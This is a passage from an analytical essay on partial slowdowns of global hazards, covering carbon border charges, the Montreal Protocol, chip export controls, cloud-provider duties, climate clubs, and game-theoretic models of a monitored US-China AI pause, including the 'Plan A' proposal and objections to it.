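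That is what the EU wanted, but it does not show that emissions fell, because the dirtier companies may have sold the same steel elsewhere. If European mills filled the gap, the charge prevented some leakage, and the benefit could be large. In India's three most important export categories, making a tonne of steel directly emits 2.6 to 2.7 times as much carbon as in the EU. With a relative danger *k* that high, a European carbon price would raise world emissions if more than about 38 percent of the lost output moved to such mills.

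Trade figures since January 2026 are harder to interpret because the EU also limits steel imports through quotas. India's iron and steel exports to the EU fell by 13 percent in the four months to April, according to Business Standard's *India's steel exports to EU may fall 24% due to CBAM*. Turkey had used more than 80 percent of its quota in January, according to ISSB's *EU finished steel imports fall 3.22% in March*, so the 9.5 percent fall in its first-quarter deliveries may have little to do with the EU's carbon border charge.

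Business Standard also describes a model by the Indian research institute ICRIER in which the charge raises EU emissions by 0.29 percent and lowers the global steel industry's emissions by 1 percent. The global figure is the better test of the policy. ICRIER sees the rise in Europe as a sign that the policy fails, but some increase there is expected when production that had leaked abroad returns.

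The EU's carbon border charge may also bring more of the world's emissions under a carbon price. Importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad from the charge, so a government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. China has expanded its carbon market, Turkey has launched one, and Japan has cited the European charge in support of its own climate policy, according to Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods*. All three countries also had other reasons for their policies. The incentive applies only to goods that the EU buys, so a country that exports little steel to the EU gains little by pricing the carbon from its steel mills.

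### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members to keep production from moving there and to persuade them to join. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under Article 4, they had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of CFC-containing products from non-members.

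A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member country would therefore have lost most of its customers. The country would also have lost access to members' CFCs, and staying outside became more expensive as more countries joined. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The trade limits were only one reason the CFC phase-out succeeded. Developing countries had extra time to phase out CFCs, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund that would pay for the change. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Substitutes were also becoming available, which made a phase-out much cheaper than giving up fossil fuels would be.

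Members also considered banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided this was not feasible because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. The carbon border charge faces the same problem with almost every shipment, since officers can't tell from a steel beam how much carbon its maker emitted. The charge therefore depends heavily on verified reports and default values.

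In the 1990s, smugglers took advantage of the Montreal Protocol's different deadlines by bringing cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe from countries that could still legally make them. Once every country had joined the treaty, its limits on trade with non-members could not stop producers in member countries from breaking the rules.

### How monitoring exposed banned CFC-11

CFC-11 was mainly used to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and its concentration in the atmosphere was falling. Scientists can estimate how much still escapes from the rate of that fall:

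**yearly emissions = amount that breaks down − fall in the amount in the air**

The atmosphere holds about five million tonnes of CFC-11, and about a fiftieth of that, 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted 65,000. Some emissions are normal because old refrigerators and buildings still leak.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old equipment could not easily explain the increase, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

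The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and in July 2018 reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces had used CFC-11, a banned chemical. CFC-11 was cheap, while limits on a legal substitute had raised the substitute's price. Those limits had apparently helped push companies back to the older, more harmful chemical.

Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source of a global increase in CFC-11 emissions. Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced polluted air back along the winds in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come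 from the same region or from the large parts of the world that were too far from any station.

China's government inspected foam makers and acted against illegal production of CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions of the gas fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the increase. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

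Monitoring revealed the violation, located much of it and confirmed that it had largely stopped. Exposure may also have caused the decline, but this is less certain. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, which can escape when factories make CFC-11, fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. This suggests that production dropped in 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the first paper appeared. But inspections and publicity probably made returning to CFC-11 less attractive.

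The increase in CFC-11 emissions went undetected for about five years, even though distant stations could measure the gas without anyone's permission. A secret AI training run would be harder to detect because it leaves no such trace in the air.

### Controls on advanced chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Unlike a border charge, these controls can slow outsiders' existing programmes, whether or not American companies also slow down. American limits on funding for foreign pathogen research work similarly, by withholding money.

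Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for stricter controls. It claims that computing power matters more than any other input and that existing controls work, but that Chinese companies stay close by getting around them. In one case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May.

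Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies stopped both these workarounds and the copying of American models, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. This estimate comes from the company's own scenario rather than from measurement, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from measures that hold them back. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip and cloud controls.

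Critics fear the controls will encourage China to develop its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made that argument in 2025 when he called the controls a failure, though his company loses sales because of them. Anthropic replies that China's big investment programmes began years before the controls. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

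Those percentages show that China is far from replacing American chips, but not whether the controls spurred substitutes. Huawei's share would halve if its output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled. Measuring the effect of the controls would also require knowing how much Huawei would have produced without them.

Independent evidence on the gap between the two countries' models is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, a short lead for a country with perhaps ten times China's computing power. The controls may have achieved little because smuggling and remote access undermine them. Or they may have slowed Chinese research considerably, while copying made up much of the difference. In that case, the gap would be even shorter without the controls.

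Chinese executives quoted by Anthropic describe the chip shortage as a serious constraint. Their testimony deserves some weight because it contradicts Beijing's official line, although companies that want more chips have a reason to complain. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. Substitutes are less of a risk to a slowdown of a year or two than to one of ten years, because China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines.

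### Limits on copying model outputs

Distillation gives Chinese developers another way to keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so such copying can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

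To limit the copying of their models, AI companies can check identities, look for patterns across accounts and share warnings with each other. Anthropic wants the government to help and Congress to declare such copying illegal. Stricter checks inconvenience honest customers, and a copier can still open new accounts or buy access through a third party.

In Gan's simple model, halving all diffusion would eventually double a six-month lead to 12 months if the leader keeps going at full speed. After 18 months, the lead would be about ten months. But AI models' outputs are only one source of diffusion, so preventing others from copying them would have a smaller effect.

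### Rules that follow products into a market

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies if they sell an AI system in the EU or if people there use its output. A provider outside the EU may have to appoint a representative inside it. A developer that moves from Paris to London is still bound by the rules if it keeps its French customers. This removes one reason to relocate and puts European and foreign competitors under the same duties.

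Compliance costs can be significant for small developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 per system, or an increase of up to 17 percent in development costs. The largest fines are €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. These penalties discourage open violations but also give companies a reason to look for legal ways around the rules.

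Yew and colleagues describe several ways companies could avoid the new EU law, though they had seen little evidence of companies using them. A company could keep its system off the EU market, claim a research exemption, or add a human reviewer and argue that the system no longer has any autonomy. Similarly, when the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the definition.

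Market rules also do not cover dangers that arise before a sale. A company can train a powerful model in another country and use it for its own research without offering it to anyone in Europe. The AI Act does not limit how fast AI is developed either. It would reduce global risk mainly by lowering relative danger *k*, if foreign developers adopted the same safety measures everywhere to avoid maintaining separate versions.

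A speed limit could use the same design. If a country also barred models developed elsewhere in breach of its limit, a company that moved abroad to avoid the limit would lose its customers in that country. Regulators would then have to verify how a company had developed its model, much as customs officers have to establish how a foreign mill made its steel.

### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are better placed to see how developers work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies identify their customers, keep records of large jobs, check that developers follow the rules and cut off those that don't. A cloud company can stop renting out a chip at any time, whereas a government can do little about one that has already been sold abroad.

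Much of this would not require reading a customer's data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. The pattern of use can also help show whether the customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot yet check finer details, such as the training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

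President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ operations. A developer could avoid any such threshold by splitting a run among providers. A run on 40,000 of the chips in the example would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. If the developer divided the work equally among four providers, each would see only a quarter of it and might report nothing. Splitting a run this way is technically awkward, but detecting it would require providers to share records.

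Developers can also buy their own chips or rent from a provider in a country without such duties. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will migrate unless many countries adopt the scheme. Rules for American cloud companies could apply to their data centres in Southeast Asia but would not apply to a locally owned competitor. Foreign customers worried about American surveillance might switch to that competitor, which could leave American providers with less business and less knowledge of what developers do.

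### What each measure reduces

| Measure | Displacement | Uncovered remainder | Covered actors' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon border charge | Reduces leakage through imports | May shrink it if other countries price carbon | Reduces losses at home but not on exports |
| Montreal Protocol trade limits | Remove most of the reason to move production | Shrink it by encouraging countries to join | Protect members from non-members' competition |
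| Chip controls | Make it harder for outsiders to expand | Slow outsiders' own research | Protect AI developers but cost chipmakers sales |
| Limits on copying | Little direct effect | Slow the progress outsiders get from the leader | Protect AI developers' revenue |
| AI Act's foreign reach | Removes the gain from moving while still selling in the EU | May make outsiders' systems safer | Puts foreign competitors under the same rules |
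| Duties on cloud companies | Stop developers from simply renting chips abroad, if the duties apply there | Can deny outsiders computing power | May cost cloud companies customers |

Measures that act on products work only to the extent that the hazard depends on sales to the countries applying them. The Montreal Protocol could influence nearly all CFC production because its members were the main customers. The EU buys only a small part of the world's steel, so most foreign mills can ignore its carbon border charge. A laboratory accident or an AI system that its developer never sells involves no product for customs officers to stop. In such cases, governments can act only on inputs such as money and chips, or on the people and companies that do the work.

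## How much coverage a slowdown needs and how it is held

Import charges and chip controls limit what outsiders do. The alternative is to bring more of them into the slowdown. The benefit depends on the hazard, and often more on which actors join than on how many.

### The same coverage for four hazards

Suppose actors responsible for 60 percent of a hazard halve their contribution and no one else slows down. The table shows results for a favourable and an unfavourable version of this slowdown, using the formulas for climate rules, laboratory accidents, regional lockdowns and AI races.

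| Hazard | No slowdown | 60% coverage, favourable | 60% coverage, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases: time until the budget runs out | 20 years | 28 years (5% leakage) | 25 years (30% leakage) |
| Laboratory accidents: average wait | 100 years | 140 years (L = 5%, k = 1) | 94 years (L = 30%, k = 4) |
| Infections: time to grow tenfold | 5.7 generations | 47 generations (covered people live in every region) | 6.5 generations (covered people all live in one region) |
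| AI race: time until the first dangerous system | 24 months | 28 months (A and B slow down) | 24 months (B, C and D slow down) |

For greenhouse gases, the delay is more than five years even in the unfavourable case, and it grows steadily with coverage. At a leakage rate of 15 percent, a five-year delay requires 47 percent coverage and a ten-year delay requires 78 percent. No single country is essential, but a coalition cannot reach 78 percent without most of the largest emitters.

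Covering more laboratories reduces the risk of an accident only if Lk is below 1. In the unfavourable case Lk is 1.2, so each additional laboratory that cuts back on the same terms makes an accident more likely. It is most important for the slowdown to include the riskiest laboratories and the countries where displaced work would be most dangerous.

The infection row shows the largest difference between the two cases. If the 60 percent who halve their transmission are spread across every region, the average reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 1.05, and coverage of just over two thirds would bring it below 1 and end the epidemic. If the 60 percent all live in one region, joint growth falls only to 1.43, as in the two-region lockdown example, and the covered region's epidemic runs about eight generations behind its neighbour's. A slowdown therefore needs the region with the fewest restrictions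 to take part.

The AI row uses the four developers, A, B, C and D, who would finish in months 24, 26, 28 and 34 without a pause. A has 40 percent of the industry's computing power, and the others have 20 percent each. If A and B slow down, they can delay the first finish by four months, to month 28, when C finishes. B, C and D also have 60 percent of the computing power between them, but if they slow down without A, they gain no time because A still finishes in month 24. If D were also due to finish in month 24, then A, B and C could stop completely, with 80 percent of the computing power between them, and still gain no time.

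### Why coalitions stay small

A broad slowdown can benefit everyone and still collapse, because each member may do better by leaving while the others continue. In a model with ten identical countries, cutting emissions by q units costs a country q²/2, and each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country. A country that considers only itself cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. If s countries form a coalition and take each other's benefits into account, each of them cuts s units.

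| Countries in the coalition | Total cut | Net gain of each member | What a member would gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

With all ten in the coalition, each gains 50, compared with 9.5 if every country acts for itself. But a member that left would gain 81.5, because the other nine would still cut nine units each and the leaver would save almost all of its own costs. Subtracting a member's gain from a leaver's gives:

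**advantage of leaving = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2**

A country gains by leaving any coalition of more than three, however many countries there are. When only three members remain, total emissions fall by 16 units, compared with the 10 that the countries would have cut anyway and the 100 that would be best for all of them.

Some countries have good reason to act alone. Richter and Wanner estimate that cutting EU emissions by a further third would cost the EU about $12.5 billion and prevent $150 billion to $850 billion of climate damage worldwide. To break even, the EU would need to receive about 8 percent of that benefit at the low estimate, or 1.5 percent at the high one. If every country cut by a third, the cost would be $1.3 trillion and the benefit $2 trillion to $11 trillion, so the world would still gain overall, but it is less clear that each country would.

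In the same simulations, countries rich in fossil fuels and other resources lose 0.7 percent of their real income when the EU acts alone and 8.3 percent when the whole world does. Much of this loss comes from falling demand for what they sell, so they bear it whether or not they join the coalition. This gives them a strong interest in keeping the coalition small.

Low participation also makes the slowdown more expensive for those who take part. Suppose the world needs a 20 percent cut in emissions, and a country's cost rises with the square of its percentage cut. If every country joins, each cuts by 20 percent. If only countries with half the emissions join, each must cut by 40 percent, which quadruples its cost and doubles the total cost. Leakage would raise costs further, and higher costs give members more reason to leave.

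### Climate clubs

A coalition can change this calculation by making it costly to stay outside. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015. As Richter and Wanner describe it, members agree on a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Such a tariff would affect all the goods a non-member exports to the club, whereas the EU's carbon border charge affects only a few carbon-heavy products.

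How large the penalty must be depends on how much the club asks of its members. In the ten-country example, let every member commit to a fixed cut of q units. A country that leaves saves most of its costs and loses only the benefit of its own cut, so it stays only if the penalty for leaving is at least:

**penalty = (q − 1)²/2**

The penalty has to be 2 for a cut of three units and 40.5 for the ideal cut of ten units. If all ten countries join a club that asks for the three-unit cut, each has a net gain of 25.5. That is half of what the ideal cut would give them, but more than twice what the coalition of three achieves without penalties. A club with a weak penalty can therefore do better by asking everyone for moderate cuts than by asking for deep cuts that drive members away.

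A tariff also hurts an exporter more when the club buys more of its goods. Two small countries buy too little from a large exporter to threaten it much, so the first members have the weakest means of recruiting others. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits likewise put more pressure on outsiders as the group of members grew.

The existing G7-led Climate Club, which Germany proposed in 2022, has no such penalty. It has 38 members, but Richter and Wanner call it a loose association that shares little with Nordhaus's idea except the name. They simulated a much stronger version, in which every member cuts emissions by a third and the club charges for carbon at its border. The last column of the table converts their results into a delay, assuming the world would otherwise use up its carbon budget in 20 years.

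| Who cuts emissions | Cut by each member | Fall in world emissions | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 33% | 2.5% | 0.5 years |
| EU and United States | 33% | 7.1% | 1.5 years |
| EU and the rest of the G7 | 33% | 9.2% | 2.0 years |
| EU and the other members of the G7-led club | 33% | 12.5% | 2.9 years |
| EU, United States and China | 33% | up to 16% | 3.8 years |
| EU, United States and China | 50% | up to 23% | 6.0 years |

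The club falls short mainly because China is not in it. China emits more than the next five largest emitters combined. A coalition of just the EU, the United States and China would cut world emissions by more than the whole G7-led club, but still not by enough to meet the 2-degree target. The simulations take membership as given, so they do not test whether China or the United States would want to join.

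Fear of losing industry can weaken climate policy even when two governments both want to act. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) models two neighbouring regions with a fixed total amount of industry that can move between them. Factories attract other factories because suppliers and skilled workers gather nearby, while a carbon price makes the places with the most emissions less attractive. Small differences between places fade if the carbon price is above a threshold, but below it they grow until industry is concentrated in a few places.

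In the numerical example, the threshold is 0.445 on an abstract scale of policy strength. Each government would choose 0.443 if it ignored the policy's effect on where factories locate. When each considers the factories it might lose to the other, both choose 0.349. When they decide together, they choose 0.446, because a factory that moves from one to the other is not a loss to the pair. Without cooperation, industry is more than ten times as concentrated, measured by squared differences in density, and emissions are about 2.6 percent higher.

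The rise in emissions depends on the assumption that factories emit more per unit of output when they are close together. Martiradonna's European data give this assumption little support. Across 193 regions, 10 percent more industrial output goes with only 4 to 7 percent more emissions, so regions with more industry tend to emit less per unit of output. The finding that separate governments choose weaker policies does not depend on this assumption, and it resembles what Holtz and colleagues found for uncoordinated lockdowns. The model has only two governments, so it can't show how large a coalition would hold together.

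### A pause that two rivals can check

A pause in AI development would need fewer participants than a climate treaty if only two countries were near the frontier of AI. Neither could keep developing for long while the other paused, so the main problem would be secret cheating.

Gan uses the same model as for a slowdown by one country to estimate what a mutual pause could add. If both countries stop for 12 months and continue safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, which lowers the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. But if the first arrival doesn't end the danger, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

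Whether two governments would keep such an agreement depends on what each expects from keeping it, breaking it and refusing it. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control over the outcome of AI development is worth another 4. When both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control. The value of each outcome is the chance of survival times the combined worth of survival and the country's expected share of control, minus the costs of that outcome.

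| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race. Without monitoring, though, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.

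Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat if a country that discovers cheating still has time to restart its own programme. The cheater then gets the value of a race, 1.0, instead of 3.2. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability q, a cheater can expect 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q). This falls below the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once q exceeds about 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a violation. The threat to restart is believable because the country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait.

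How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, w, the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 percent requires:

**m = 0.383/w**

The monitoring needed is m = 0.383/w, where w is the window in months, so halving the window doubles the monitoring. This monitoring costs each country 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Setting 27 × 0.383/w equal to 1.5 gives a minimum window of about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the governments could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost them more than they gain from the agreement.

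### Why the agreement runs out of time

The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips for their customers, so the later a secret programme starts, the more computing power it has from its first day. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but the follower would need less and less time to close it.

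| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the countries do better by keeping the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time falls to the 6.9-month minimum at month 18.9. An inspection standard written at the start could fail before then. A standard that detects violations within ten months would be fast enough on the first day, but a follower that began cheating at month 12 would overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

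The table below shows how the end date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, with inspections | Month 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
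| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race | Month 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | It never starts |

Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the example, it reduces the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Keeping the agreement is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes cheating less tempting and inspections more worthwhile. The minimum window falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months.

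A more direct remedy would be for the agreement to also stop the growth of both countries' computing power. The catch-up time in Gan's model would then no longer fall, so the agreement would not run out of time for this reason. Stopping that growth would be far more burdensome than inspections, since it would also limit ordinary uses of AI.

In the last row, the rivals are too close to begin an agreement, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is less than the minimum window. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would fall to about 3.4 months and they could begin one. Two countries with equal AI systems have no lead to protect them, so they can cooperate only if a cheater would need a long head start to do decisive harm. If the required head start is 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if it is six months, no agreement is possible.

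The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values, survival chances and monitoring costs without evidence. Gan also set the risk lower in the game than in the rest of the model. With the model's own 80 percent risk from racing, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. With the lower of Gan's two risk levels, racing is less dangerous, so the pause is worth less and the agreement lasts hardly any time.

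The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less to gain from cheating. Other simplifications favour an agreement, since inspectors never raise a false alarm and letting a rival's inspectors into a country's data centres does not expose its military secrets. But the model leaves out renegotiation and the trust countries could build over repeated reviews, both of which might make a real agreement last longer.

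In this model, monitoring that is just enough to make cheating unattractive would not reassure a cautious government, because a cheater would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

### Plan A

The most detailed public proposal for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends, rather than predicts, "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but his account is not independent because he helped write the scenario.

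The agreement begins with the United States and China, which control most of the chip industry. A few companies design advanced AI chips, and a few factories in these two countries and places under their strong influence make them. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and power use, then move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Rodriguez and Cox add that the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

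According to the plan, the two governments could find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. That is much higher coverage than any climate treaty has, but a race needs it because a single hidden project could finish first. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. They estimate that monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one to two years to develop.

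Phones and home computers would stay outside the system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could link in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

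Under Plan A, AI development continues for several years before it pauses. The two countries make their agreement in 2029, according to Gan's summary. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable models in the monitored data centres, up to a limit that both governments raise at the same time. In about 2035, the countries pause development with AI systems at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Gan says the pause lasts five years, while Alexander says about ten.

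The agreement could not last indefinitely. Alexander expects political trust to fail eventually, as it did with New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026. As chips and training methods improve, a university's computers might someday be able to train a dangerous system. A country might also use the missing 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project, though the authors think it would need more than a decade to become decisive.

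Under Gan's square-root rule for research speed, a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the chips would advance at about 12 percent of the speed of a project that used all of them. Work that takes two years at full scale would take the hidden project about 16 years. But if researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, the hidden project could finish the same work in about five years.

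A five-year pause is much longer than any of the agreements in Gan's tables. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gan's cheater secretly uses its whole normal programme, whereas a cheater under Plan A would have only its hidden chips. Chip tracking would lengthen the response window, perhaps by years. But Plan A lets the total number of chips keep growing, so a government that openly took back its own data centres in the later years would have enormous computing power from the first day.

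The plan's response to an open violation is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's AI data centres but would lose its own.

### Objections to Plan A

Critics doubt that the two governments would agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can't settle a dispute over relative power. Plan A would offer China access to research and time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In Gan's model, the more the agreement lets China catch up, the less time either country has to respond to cheating.

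China may also see no need for an agreement. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that China trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies. A confident government might not accept the plan's intrusive inspections to avert a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to join, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

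The same essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue until China gives in. Countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by threats. Here the final threat would be to destroy a large part of both economies, and the evidence for carrying it out would be much less clear than a missile on a radar screen. The author who replied had no better procedure to offer but maintained that even an unstructured agreement, with full transparency about research, would be safer than a race. That is a reasonable defence of the plan's aim, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign before knowing the rules.

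Monitoring data centres could also let governments read most of what people do with AI. Plan A reserves some computing power for private use, but the critic doubts that governments would respect the limit once the monitoring equipment was in place. According to Plan A, the plan would still work if much more were reserved.

The technical estimates are uncertain too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on behalf of the team says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. But *Additional research for Plan A* says team members disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

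Other critics accept the danger but want a different kind of slowdown. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued for restricting the publication of AI research, because tracking chips is not enough if researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan already tries to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. The two governments would also still see the restricted research and could use an efficient method in secret.

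Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a complete shutdown. According to the blogger Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people who use AI systems for safety work to convince themselves of wrong answers. The plan's authors take a shutdown seriously but think countries would find it harder to accept and maintain. People who do not expect superintelligence soon object to any such agreement because they see major drawbacks and no danger to justify them. Zvi notes that their objection follows from their forecast, so the details of the plan are unlikely to change their minds.

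Another proposal would strictly limit the supply of chips but let research on methods continue. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. The limits would avoid a growing stock of chips, which shortens the response window in Gan's model and which other critics of Plan A fear could power a sudden race if the agreement failed. But they would also give up much of the economic growth that, under Plan A, is meant to keep both countries in the agreement.
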